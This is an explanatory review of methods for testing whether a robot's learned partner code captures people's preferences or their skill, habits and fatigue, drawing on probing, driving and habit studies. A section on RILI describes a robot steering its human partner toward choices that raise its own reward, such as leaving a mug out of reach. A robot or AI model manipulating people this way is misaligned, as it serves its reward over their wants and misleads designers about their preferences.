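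For a household robot, the equivalent control would randomly assign each person a mug as their favourite and keep the same one for all their sessions. If a probe predicts these made-up favourites on later days, it is relying on the person's identity. Experimenters can prevent this by splitting the data by person, so that each person's sessions are used either to fit the probe or to test it, but not both.

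Splitting by person also guards against flattering results from small studies. If each of n people has a code of k random numbers, a linear probe with a constant explains on average this share of the variance in any rating, among the people it was fitted to:

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

With eight numbers, as in LILI, and 30 people, that is 8/29, or about 28%. On new people, the same probe would be useless.

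### How to probe for stated preferences

No published study appears to have probed a robot's latent for human partners against those people's stated preferences. The closest work compares latents with other things people report, such as their experience with Overcooked, which Zhang and colleagues asked about. *Shareable Driving Style Learning and Analysis with a Hierarchical Latent Model* (2023) asked drivers to rate their own aggressiveness, and Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, trained a code partly to predict such reports. But people don't necessarily want a car to drive as aggressively as they do.

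Some latents contain stated preferences because their designers train them on such preferences. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) learns a code for each user of a language model from the user's choices between pairs of replies, so we would expect the code to predict choices. A probe is a good way to find out whether a code trained to predict behaviour also contains stated preferences.

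A suitable study would recruit people whose behaviour was not in the encoder's training data and have them work with the robot on several days. The experimenters would store each person's z after every session and collect stated preferences without showing them to the robot. They should ask about situations in which ability makes little difference, such as which mug the woman would like the robot to hand her. They could also ask her to rate how much she would want to arrange the top shelf herself if the robot brought it within reach, and to choose between videos of two ways to share the work. Repeating each question on another day would show how much her answers vary, which limits how accurately any probe can predict them.

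The order of the options in each question also needs care. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used probes on a language model's internal states, as it read two replies, to predict which reply people had preferred. A linear probe was right for about 61% of new pairs. An earlier version of the work had always put the preferred reply first when testing a more complex evaluator, and that evaluator had learned to favour the first reply. Experimenters could make the same mistake by always putting the woman's favourite mug on the left.

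The experimenters would also measure the other causes of behaviour in each session:

- **Skill:** how high the person can reach without pain, and how quickly they can shelve ten tins when asked to hurry.
- **Fatigue:** how tired they feel before and after the session, and whether their speed on a short standard task has dropped.
- **Attention:** which objects they looked at, using an eye tracker, or which mugs they remember seeing.

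They would then fit one probe that predicts stated preferences from these measurements alone, and another that uses the measurements together with z. The difference between their scores on new people measures what the latent adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues developed this approach for language models in *Conditional probing* (2021), to measure information that a representation contains and a baseline doesn't. They found that some properties, including part of speech, remained accessible in deeper layers than earlier studies had suggested. Accounting for a baseline can therefore reveal information in a representation, as well as show that some of it was already in the baseline.

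For ratings, the score could be the error reduction from *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which averages the control error over ten random shuffles of the labels:

$$1-\frac{\text{error with the real labels}}{\text{error with shuffled labels}}$$

If the probe misses the woman's rating by 0.9 points on average with the real labels and by 1.5 points with shuffled labels, the error reduction is 0.4. A negative value means the error was larger with the real labels.

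### When skill predicts preference

Suppose that people who are better at reaching also tend to want the top shelf for themselves, and that the correlation between the two is 0.8. If S is skill and P is preference, both scaled to have a variance of 1, then

$$P = 0.8\,S + 0.6\,E$$

where E stands for everything about the preference that is unrelated to skill, scaled the same way. Now suppose that the latent contains skill and nothing else. A probe for preference will still explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in what people want. In most human studies that would count as an excellent result. But once the probe also has an exact measure of skill, the latent adds nothing.

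The table compares this case with some alternatives, assuming unlimited data and linear probes.

| What the latent contains | Variance in preference explained by the latent alone | Explained by the skill test alone | Added by the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill only | 64% | 64% | 0% |
| Preference only | 100% | 64% | 36% |
| An equal mix of both | 90% | 64% | 36% |
| Skill only, but the skill test is noisy | 64% | 45% | 19% |

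A latent that mixes skill and preference adds as much to the prediction of preference as one that contains only preference, because the probe can use the skill test to subtract the skill. To tell the two latents apart, the experimenters can test whether z helps to predict skill once they know the preference. It would add 36% for the mixture and nothing for the latent that contains only preference.

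The last row shows how this method can mislead. In it, only 70% of the variation in test scores reflects real differences in skill, and the rest is noise. The test therefore explains 0.7 × 64%, or about 45%, of the variance in preference. The latent seems to add another 19%, but only because it measures skill better than the test does. It contains no information about preference beyond what skill provides. A small gain over one quick reaching test is therefore weak evidence that the latent represents preference, and experimenters should measure skill in several ways and estimate how noisy each measure is.

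Controlling for skill can also be too strict. The woman may really have come to prefer mug B because her shoulder made mug A a nuisance. The analysis excludes the part of her preference that skill predicts, even if the latent represents all of it. Recruiting people whose wants and abilities don't match, such as people with sore shoulders who still want the top shelf, would help much more than recruiting more people whose wants and abilities match.

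Shuffling labels can provide a further check. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models for internal states that lead to a correct answer. A state's position in the chain of reasoning partly predicts success, so one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. In the kitchen, experimenters could shuffle stated preferences only among people with about the same reach. If the latent contained only skill, a probe would then do about equally well on the real and shuffled labels.

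### Does the robot use what a probe can read?

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information can be read from the latent, and the robot may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT uses a property by erasing it from the model's internal vectors and checking whether BERT still predicted words correctly.

To erase a property, they fitted a linear probe, removed the direction it used and repeated this until a new probe could do little better than always guess the most common label. For a single direction u of length 1, the edit is

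$$z' = z-(u\cdot z)\,u$$

Any edit could damage a network, so they also removed the same number of random directions. These are three of the six properties they tested:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before erasing | After erasing | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
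| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily read where phrases start, yet erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the model relied on a property. How much the model relied on a property also depended on the task. When the model had to predict hidden words, erasing phrase starts lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for erasing random directions.

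Agents that coordinate with partners can have the same problem. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) compared two cooking agents built on language models. In an open kitchen, the agents identified what their partner was doing with 79% and 78% accuracy. But one failed to act on a correct estimate at 20% of decision points and the other at 41%, for example by continuing with a job that the partner had already taken over. The better agent interrupted its plan when the partner's actions contradicted its estimate. Both agents had explicit estimates, which are easier to inspect than a latent, but these still often failed to affect what the agents did.

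Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that their robot uses information about its partner. They compared its actions in the same kitchen situation with partners at different stages of training. In all five layouts, the actions differed more than they did after the stages were shuffled. In one situation, the upper pot needed one more onion and the right-hand pot needed two. With a well-trained partner, the robot tended to put its onion in the nearer right-hand pot, apparently relying on the partner to bring the second. With a beginner, it more often went to the upper pot, which ensured one soup. The robot chooses its actions from the latent, so this information must have passed through it. The information could still be a trace of the partner's recent movements rather than an estimate of skill, since nobody edited the latent to test this.

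An erasing experiment on a household robot would be simple to run, but skill and preference would be hard to separate. Suppose the latent has one number for skill and one for preference, again with a correlation of 0.8. An edit that removes every linear trace of preference leaves only 36% of the variance in skill readable. If the robot then becomes a worse partner, the cause may be the lost information about skill. Elazar and colleagues addressed a similar problem by giving the erased property back to the model as a separate input and retraining the layers after it. For most properties the model recovered, which suggests that the edit had removed little else that mattered. Experimenters could give the robot back each person's skill score in the same way. If its performance recovered fully, they would have no evidence that it had been using the preference.

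A crude edit could also remove too much from a partner latent with only eight numbers. To erase information about where phrases start, Elazar and colleagues removed 36 directions from much longer vectors. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases this method did less damage than removing random directions, which makes its results hard to interpret. The two newer methods in the title are more precise and didn't have this problem. The paper recommends trying mean projection first because it is quicker to compute.

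Experimenters can also change a preference in the woman's code instead of erasing it. They would add a multiple of a direction that leaves the skill probe's prediction the same, until the preference probe's prediction changed from mug B to mug A. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared both kinds of edit in language models. Every method traded off changing the chosen property completely against leaving other properties alone, but edits that replaced one value with another were generally more reliable than edits that removed the property.

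If the robot uses that direction to represent the woman's preference, it should hand her mug A and still keep the heavy tins off the top shelf. If it hands her mug A but also starts leaving the top shelf for her to fill, the edit has changed its estimate of her shoulder too. If nothing changes, the robot probably wasn't using that direction, even if the probe could read it well.

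## What people do compared with what they say they want

People often want a robot to do a job differently from how they do it themselves. In those cases, even a latent that describes their behaviour perfectly is a poor guide to what the robot should do. Researchers have tested this most directly with cars, because a simulator can record how somebody drives and then drive them the same way.

### Driving and being driven

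In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 15 students to drive a simulated 9.6-mile route. The students returned on a later date to ride through parts of it as passengers in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own. They also changed the scenery and smoothed out jitter in the steering, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving from the simulator's quirks.

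The passengers rated how much they would want each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own. Basu and colleagues scored each style's defensiveness using features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in a turn. The styles that passengers rated highest for everyday use were significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 passengers preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four driving tasks.

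Most of the students thought they were choosing their own style. In each task, 80–93% gave their top rating to the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46–67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of their preferred style correlated at 0.86 with the defensiveness of their perceived style, but perceived style correlated at only 0.40 with how they actually drove. If actual driving affected preferences only through this perception, the correlation between driving and preferences would be about 0.86 × 0.40 = 0.34, and driving would explain 12% of the variance in preferences. This estimate is rough because the two correlations alone are consistent with any value from about −0.1 to 0.8. If it is right, though, even a perfect record of how a student drove would be a poor predictor of how they wanted a car to drive.

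The 0.86 could arise because people want a car to drive as they think they drive, or because they enjoy a ride and then assume that it resembled their own driving. The study can't separate these explanations because people answered both questions in the same interview.

The study was also small, and its significance test treated about 60 choices by 15 people as independent. The shift was significant in only two of the four tasks. In another, which involved changing lanes behind a slow car and merging back, people on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. While the car was replaying one passenger's own driving, that passenger complained that it left more room than they would have.

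The students may still have been driving the way they wanted to. A gap that feels comfortable to a driver may alarm the same person as a passenger, and Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when somebody else is driving. A robot could therefore infer correctly what a person wants while driving and still be wrong about how they want the car to drive. Similarly, the woman in the kitchen may drop tins onto a shelf herself but want the robot to set them down gently.

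*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, found much the same confusion. Participants often misclassified their own driving style and generally rated it below two of the alternatives.

### Codes for driving style and for teaching mistakes

MAVERIC, the driving system from Schrum and colleagues, adds a learned code to this comparison by describing each driver with three numbers. Its networks use these numbers to predict the driver's speed, following distance and lane changes. They also predict the driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving, which gives the code a direction for more aggressive driving. Thirty people provided the training data, and 24 others took part in the test.

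The test drivers' positions along this direction correlated at 0.49 with their average speed, 0.47 with their number of lane changes and 0.92 with their questionnaire scores. The last correlation is the least informative, because training had aligned the direction with the same questionnaire.

The drivers then rode in a car that mimicked them, a more aggressive version and a more cautious one. A fourth car kept their level of aggression and changed other aspects of their style. To produce the aggressive and cautious versions, Schrum and colleagues moved the driver's code along the aggressive direction u:

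$$z_{\text{car}} = z_{\text{driver}} + \delta\,u$$

The shift δ was equivalent to 15 points up or down on the questionnaire, whose scores run from 11 to 55. More than 20% of participants preferred the aggressive car, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. The robot can get z_driver by watching these people drive, but it also needs δ, which their driving may not reveal.

Personality may help predict δ. More conscientious drivers tended to rate the cautious car as more competent than the one that copied them, with a correlation of 0.71. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to favour the aggressive car, although some earlier studies found that aggressive drivers want cautious ones. The paper acknowledges that these results are exploratory and come from many correlations among 24 people. It doesn't report whether the code itself predicted which car a person preferred,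 though that would have been the most useful figure for judging partner latents.

Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), in *MIND MELD*, learned a different kind of code, which describes how people err when they correct a robot. Teachers watched a simulated car drive towards an orange ball among obstacles and turned a steering wheel to show what it should be doing. For a set of calibration runs, the researchers computed the ideal steering o at each moment with a planning program and compared it with the teacher's correction a:

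$$d_t = o_t - a_t$$

A network learned to predict this difference from the teacher's corrections and a code for that teacher. Among 118 people, 76 of whom provided the training data, the code correlated at −0.47 with the tendency to turn the wheel too far or not far enough, and at 0.49 with the tendency to correct early or late. It correlated with video-game experience at only 0.19.

The code brought the corrections of the 42 new teachers 38% closer to the ideal. A car trained on the improved corrections reached the ball 2.1 times as often as one trained by DAgger, a standard method that uses corrections as given. The teachers also rated the first car as more likeable, intelligent and trustworthy. But people will naturally rate a car higher if it reaches its goal more often, and the ratings don't measure how each teacher wanted it to steer.

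MIND MELD's code represents something close to skill because its designers fixed the goal and treated every deviation from the planner's steering as a mistake. If a teacher steered wide of an obstacle because she wanted the car to keep its distance, the network would treat this as over-correction and remove the extra distance before the car could learn it.

Some evidence suggests that teachers didn't particularly want to steer the way they did. In a follow-up, *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot gave teachers feedback based on how their demonstrations fell short. Their demonstrations improved on two kinds of error, as we would expect if the errors came from limited skill, though some teachers may simply have done as the robot told them.

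The gap between ability and preference also appears in household tasks. In *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people to demonstrate tasks to a robot arm, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher and then closing the dishwasher. Over a series of interactions, the robot estimated each person's preferences. For the main study, with 20 people, the researchers built an interface for exploring motions that could each be improved on one objective only by making them worse on another.

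Participants showed no overall preference for human-like movement. They wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations, and their preferences varied by person and task. People may demonstrate a jerky movement because it is the best they can do. A latent trained to predict their movements has to account for the jerks, and a robot that treated the latent as a preference would reproduce them.

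### What RILI's user studies measured

RILI, the successor to LILI, has two codes for each partner. The strategy code z describes what the person did in one interaction, such as which block they picked up. The dynamics code p summarises how their strategy has been changing, for example whether they tend to copy the robot or avoid it. A further network φ uses both codes, with the robot's latest experience τ, to predict the next strategy:

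$$z^{i+1}=\phi(p,\,z^{i},\,\tau^{i})$$

RILI's designers tested it with people three times. One test, in *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022), used a simpler version with a single code. The other two are in the later paper by Parekh and Losey.

| Task | People | When the robot earns more | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing blocks | 18 | The person builds the robot's target tower | The robot's reward |
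| Tag | 22 | The robot ends up closer to the hidden person | Distance, catches and where people hid |
| Matching towers | 11 | The robot picks the person's block, with a bonus if it is the one on the far right | Matching blocks and how often each block was chosen |

In the first study, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and a person stacked them. Only the robot was given the design of the target tower. Parekh and colleagues expected everyone to build from the bottom up, so they told six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. Within 35 rounds, the robot had learned to space the blocks so that people following these rules tended to build the target tower. Anything its code captured about a person's building rule therefore largely reflected the experimenters' instructions.

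In the later studies, RILI caught people in tag 37% more often than LILI did, and it matched more blocks than LILI for 10 of the 11 tower builders. LILI reached for the middle block 87% of the time, which is a safe choice for a robot that can't predict its partner. These results show that RILI coordinates better, but none of the three studies reports how people rated the robot or what they wanted from it.

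In tag, however, people were clearly trying not to get caught. The robot started each round in the upper half of a circle, so it earned more when people hid in that half. Over the last 1,000 rounds, they hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. The robot's reward rose as its human opponents did worse, so a high reward is not evidence that the robot is giving people what they want.

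Like LILI, RILI can steer a partner towards whichever strategies earn the robot more reward. This would serve the partner if the designers had made the robot's reward depend on what the partner wants. In the tower-matching study, the robot's reward included a bonus for the block on the far right because its arm could reach that block most easily.

Steering can also distort the evidence about preferences. Suppose the woman in the kitchen likes mugs A and B equally, but her robot earns a point whenever she takes B. The robot learns to leave A at the back of the counter, where reaching it takes her 1 unit of effort. Under the logit rule, she now takes A 27% of the time, as often as she would if she preferred B by 1 unit and both mugs were within easy reach. A designer who took this for a preference would think the robot was giving her the mug she prefers. To avoid this mistake, the designer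 would need to account for where the robot puts the mugs, or ask her which she prefers.

### Can people say what they want?

Asking people what they want has its own problems, because their answers change. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people compared pairs of paths that a mobile robot might take past a person. Everyone judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the standing person's viewpoint. Between any two of these interfaces, they chose the same path only 67–69% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

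Part of the disagreement may come from the interfaces. When people's answers differed, they tended to favour shorter, straighter paths in the videos than in virtual reality, including some that passed closer to the person. A robot trained on the virtual-reality answers had an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for a robot trained on answers to the video from above. But de Heuvel and colleagues never repeated a pair of paths in the same interface, so they can't tell how much people's answers would have changed even without a change of interface.

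Suppose that the interfaces made no difference and that people pick the path they usually prefer with probability q. Two independent answers then agree with probability

$$q^{2}+(1-q)^{2}$$

An agreement of 68% gives q = 0.8. Even a robot that had learned everyone's usual preference would then predict a single answer correctly only 80% of the time. The limit is lower if some pairs are easy and others are close to ties. If people always gave the same answer to 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, the agreement and the best possible accuracy would both be 68%. A probe that predicts 70% of such answers might therefore be doing very well. If the interfaces did change people's preferences, a robot that always asked through the same interface could exceed these limits.

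People's answers also depend on what they are asked. Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, had 32 people prepare a patient's tray in a simulated hospital with two versions of a robot. One followed them and kept offering help, while the other intervened more selectively. People rated the first as clearly more intrusive (2.88 out of 5, compared with 1.91), yet 14 preferred it, 15 preferred the other and three had no preference. Some who chose the intrusive robot described it as better company in an unfamiliar place. A designer who inferred preferences from the intrusiveness ratings would have been wrong about many of the participants.

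The timing of feedback may matter too. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment on how close a robot should come to a person. Feedback that people gave on their own initiative was a better indicator of how safe they felt than feedback the system requested. The paper also reviews 20 earlier studies of robots that learned from human feedback, of which only one measured trust and only one measured perceived safety.

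Many of Basu and colleagues' passengers failed to recognise their own driving, but they do not belong on this list. They were wrong about what they had done, and people can misjudge their own behaviour and still know which ride they enjoyed.

### What a noisy report can still show

Random errors in people's answers weaken a correlation by a predictable amount. The *reliability* of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from stable differences between people and not from noise. If a latent predicts people's stable preferences with a correlation of r_true, its correlation with their ratings will be

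$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the highest correlation any latent could reach with them is about 0.71. An observed correlation of 0.5 would imply a true one of about 0.71, which is quite strong. An observed correlation of 0.1 would imply only 0.14, so noise in the ratings would not explain why it was low. Designers who want to know how well the robot would serve people should correct only for noise in the ratings, because the robot has to act on the latent as it is, even if it varies from session to session.

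Researchers can estimate reliability by asking the same question on different days, and they can raise it by averaging the answers. If one answer has reliability ρ, the average of k equally good answers has

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Four answers with a reliability of 0.5 each have a combined reliability of 0.8, which raises the limit on the correlation from 0.71 to 0.89. Answering four short questions about mugs takes a household little effort. Low reliability is a much more serious problem when the sample is small, because dividing by the square root of a poorly estimated reliability can make a weak correlation look strong.

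Noisy answers can also establish a difference between groups of choices. Basu and colleagues' passengers could choose among only four styles, so we can calculate what random choices would have produced. The average participant's own driving scored about zero for defensiveness. The aggressive and defensive cars scored −0.77 and −0.22 in the first task, −0.89 and 1.33 in the second, −1.82 and 0.77 in the third, and −1.49 and 0.72 in the fourth. Random choices would therefore have averaged about −0.15 over the four tasks, slightly more aggressive than the participants' own driving. Random choices could explain the odd result in the first task, where even the "defensive" car was more aggressive than the average participant, but not why people preferred more defensive driving overall.

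Asking again won't remove an error that people make every time. The woman may dislike admitting that her shoulder hurts, and so say each week that she wants to arrange the top shelf herself, in which case her answers would be consistent but wrong. A better test is to let her try both options before she chooses, as Basu and colleagues did on a small scale by having people ride in each car before rating it. The robot could bring the top shelf within her reach for a week, then fill it for her for a week, and ask which arrangement she would like to keep.

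## Changing skill, habit or fatigue while the goal stays fixed

When skill and preference vary together, a correlation between a latent and people's answers is hard to interpret. Experimenters can avoid much of this problem with an *intervention*, which deliberately changes one cause of behaviour and leaves the others alone. If they give the woman in the kitchen a step stool, she can reach the top shelf, but she presumably wants the same things as before. A code for her preferences should therefore stay the same, but it should change if she decides to arrange the shelf herself for a reason unrelated to reach, such as a visit from her mother.

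### What should move and what should stay

| What the latent represents | Only the goal changes | Only ability changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Moves | Stays | Moves as it did for the goal alone |
| Skill | Stays | Moves | Moves as it did for ability alone |
| A mixture | Moves | Moves | Moves for both reasons |

Every latent varies somewhat, because people behave a little differently every day. Experimenters therefore need some sessions in which they change nothing, to measure this drift. They should also look for directions within the latent instead of inspecting its numbers one by one, since training doesn't tie each number to a particular meaning. A latent that mixes the goal with skill, habit or fatigue may still contain a direction that responds only to the goal, and a robot could use that direction even though the latent as a whole fails the test.

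Staying put is harder for an encoder than it sounds. Suppose the log-odds that the woman puts an item on the top shelf herself are w − c, where w is how much she wants to arrange that shelf and c is the effort of reaching it. The stool lowers c from 3 to 1, and her mother's visit raises w from 1 to 3. The logit rule then gives these chances that she shelves an item herself:

| | Without the stool | With the stool |
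|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 12% | 50% |
| Mother's visit | 50% | 88% |

The stool and the visit have the same effect on what she does, so an encoder can't tell them apart from a record of who shelves what. It also needs the stool as an input, or some other clue, such as how far she stretches. The two 50% cells are therefore the most useful to compare, because a preference code would differ between them and a code that only summarised her placements would not.

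### A better tool or a temporary handicap

Ability is probably the easiest cause to change. A stool or a long-handled grabber improves the woman's reach within minutes, and a stiff glove or a wrist splint makes her clumsier for as long as she wears it. The experimenters should confirm the change with a measurement that doesn't involve the latent. For aimed movements, a standard choice is Fitts' law, which relates the time T of a movement to the distance D and the width W of the target:

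$$T = a + b\,\log_2\frac{2D}{W}$$

The constants a and b describe the person together with whatever tool they are using. Suppose someone with a = 0.2 seconds and b = 0.15 puts a jar into a 5-centimetre gap 40 centimetres away. The logarithm is 4, so the movement takes 0.8 seconds. If a guide rail on the shelf cuts b to 0.1, the same movement takes 0.6 seconds.

*Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation to Account for Robot Accuracy and Speed Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot designed to help a person position an object faster and more accurately. The robot controls the directions in which the motion is repeatable, and the person controls the rest. The robot keeps re-estimating the constants of Fitts' law from the person's movements and adjusts its own timing to match. The estimates converged as the two adapted to each other, and movements could become faster, though the paper leaves thorough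 human studies to future work. The constants would be a good measure of skill in an intervention test because they come from the timing of movements, not from the person's choice of goal.

A new tool also changes what the robot's sensors pick up. If no household in the training data owned a step stool, the code might change just because the input is unfamiliar. To help rule this out, the experimenters could put a sham stool in the kitchen that looks the same but is too low to help, then subtract whatever shift it causes in the code.

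The experimenters should freeze the robot's policy as well as its encoder while they collect the comparison data, so that the robot behaves the same way throughout. If it stops filling the top shelf because the woman can now reach it, her behaviour will change partly in response to the robot.

### Habits and outcomes that lose their value

Habit calls for a different procedure because experimenters can't give someone a habit for a single session. Psychologists usually change the goal instead and look for behaviour that doesn't change with it. In this test, called *outcome devaluation*, a person or animal performs an action that earns something they want. The experimenters then make that thing unwanted and see whether the action continues.

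Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the first food and the others an aversion to the second. In the test, the lever no longer produced anything, so the rats couldn't learn from new outcomes. Rats with an aversion to the first food pressed less than the others. A further test showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference. The rats were evidently pressing to get that particular food.

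In later experiments, rats that had trained for much longer kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, so their pressing had become a habit. Tricomi and colleagues reported the same in people in 2009. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack for either one day or three, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Those who trained for three days were less likely to cut back on pressing for that snack.

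Other researchers have had great difficulty reproducing this. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to create stronger habits through longer training, the last two of which closely copied the 2009 study. The Bayes factors in the table show how many times more likely the data are if training length makes no difference to devaluation than if it does.

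| Experiment | People | What they worked for | Training | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Avoiding electric shocks | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.77 |
| 1B | 72 | Avoiding loud noises | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.71 |
| 2 | 43 | Coins in a game | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 4.04 |
| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | 1 or 3 days | 3.96 |
| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | 1 or 3 days | 3.71 |

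None of the five experiments found a significant effect of longer training. Experiment 1B came closest, but its most heavily trained group adjusted about as well as its least trained one. In 3B, the three-day group had pressed the keys 11,407 times on average, compared with 2,105 for the one-day group, and still cut back when a snack lost its appeal. Bayes factors of about 4 are only moderate evidence against an effect, and some people in every experiment did keep responding for outcomes that had lost their value, though they didn't do so more after more practice.

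Tricomi and colleagues tested people inside a noisy brain scanner, which might have made it harder to act deliberately. But Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, list two further failed replications, one of them also in a scanner. They also ran their own version with 107 students, who earned money by collecting diamonds and gold bars until the researchers announced that one of the two would now cost them money. Training length again made no difference. The students who looked most habitual tended to still find the devalued item pleasant, which suggests the announcement hadn't worked on them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from the two replications. Many people who look habitual in this kind of study may therefore still want the outcome.

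The one clear success is Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, which ran on people's phones rather than in a laboratory. Participants could open a game whenever they liked to dig for gold worth real money. On day 3 or day 10, a message told them that their warehouse was full, so any more gold that day would be worthless. By the paper's statistical model, this cut the number of times people opened the game by about 88% after short training and by 72–77% after long training. Longer practice therefore had a real effect, though even the long-trained participants mostly stopped. But a score for each individual's habits didn't differ between the groups.

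*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about 50% of participants in one experiment and 30% in another. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* used the main alternative to devaluation, a test in which the reward stops depending on the action. After three days of practice, this test was no better than devaluation at detecting habits.

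These results make it hard to be confident that a few days with a robot would give anyone a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which habits took an average of 66 days to form, ranging from 18 to 254. They also point out that devaluation tests can't distinguish a strong habit from weak deliberate control, since both keep people doing what they did before. Time pressure may help reveal a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people fell back on a trained response when they had to answer very quickly but not when they had longer to prepare.

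A partner latent can miss devaluation when the person's habit continues. Suppose the woman has put the oat milk at the front of the fridge for years because her daughter has it at breakfast, and then the daughter moves out. If the woman carries on exactly as before, the encoder gets the same input and produces the same code. By the first table's criteria this looks like a skill code, since the goal changed and the latent didn't, but no encoder that relies on her behaviour could have detected the change. The experimenters would need other evidence, such as a hesitation at the fridge door, and would have to ask whether she still wants the milk there, in case her daughter visits at weekends.

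It may be more practical to interrupt the habit and leave the goal alone. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Changing the room weakens the cue for the habit without changing people's tastes. The experimenters could have the woman unpack her shopping in an unfamiliar kitchen with shelves at the same heights. If the code for her preferences changes a lot there, it probably represented her routine.

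### Rested and tired

Experimenters can study fatigue by having the same person do the same task both rested and tired. They need a measure of tiredness that doesn't come from the latent or the person's choices, and muscle activity provides one. *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* (Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that shares jobs such as sawing wood with a person. It follows the person's lead while it learns the movement, then takes over the heavy part when the person's muscles tire.

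Electrodes on the skin record the electrical activity of two shoulder muscles. The software divides each reading by the muscle's maximum to get an activity level A between 0 and 1, and from this computes a fatigue index V, also between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\begin{cases}(1-V)\,\dfrac{A}{C} & \text{while the muscle is working}\\[2ex] -V\,\dfrac{R}{C} & \text{while it is resting}\end{cases}$$

The index rises with effort, more slowly as it approaches 1, and falls during rest at a rate set by R. The capacity C differs between people and muscles. To find it, Peternel and colleagues asked each person to hold a fixed effort for as long as they could, which gives

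$$C=\frac{\text{effort}\times\text{endurance time}}{4.96}$$

They did this at efforts of 0.2 and 0.5 and averaged the results. The constant 4.96 comes from assuming that the index has reached 0.993 by the time the person gives up.

A person who can hold an effort of 0.5 for 100 seconds has a capacity of about 10. After a minute of work at an activity level of 0.2, their index is 0.70. After the same work, the index is 0.91 for a person who can hold that effort for only 50 seconds. Personal calibration makes the index useful here because identical work leaves the two people in different states.

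The index predicts fatigue by adding up past effort and doesn't measure it directly. People stopped the endurance test when the effort became uncomfortable, which depends on willingness as well as muscle. With the recovery rate that Peternel and colleagues chose, 0.5, the first person's index would halve after 14 seconds of rest. The index may therefore track shoulder fatigue during a bout of sawing, but it would miss tiredness from a whole day of standing.

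Experimenters can check for fatigue in the muscle signal itself. *Influence of Muscle Fatigue on Electromyogram-Kinematic Correlation During Robot-Assisted Upper Limb Training* (2020) found that the signal's average power rose and its median frequency fell in the most active muscles during robot-assisted arm exercises. Peternel and colleagues warn that frequency is difficult to use when effort changes quickly, so experimenters could measure it before and after each session while the person holds a light weight still. Peternel, Fang and colleagues later introduced a method that estimates the fatigue of individual arm muscles, in *A selective muscle fatigue management approach to ergonomic human-robot co-manipulation* (2019). This method would help to locate a tired shoulder.

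The woman in the kitchen should tire herself with an exercise separate from the shopping, because unpacking bags until she was worn out would also make her more practiced and more bored. Before she starts unpacking, she could tire her shoulders with a light weight on one day and tire her legs on another. Both would leave her weary, but only the shoulder exercise should make the top shelf much harder to reach. A code that shifts equally after both is probably responding to her general energy or mood, while one that shifts only after the shoulder exercise is responding to her reach, or to wants that depend on it.

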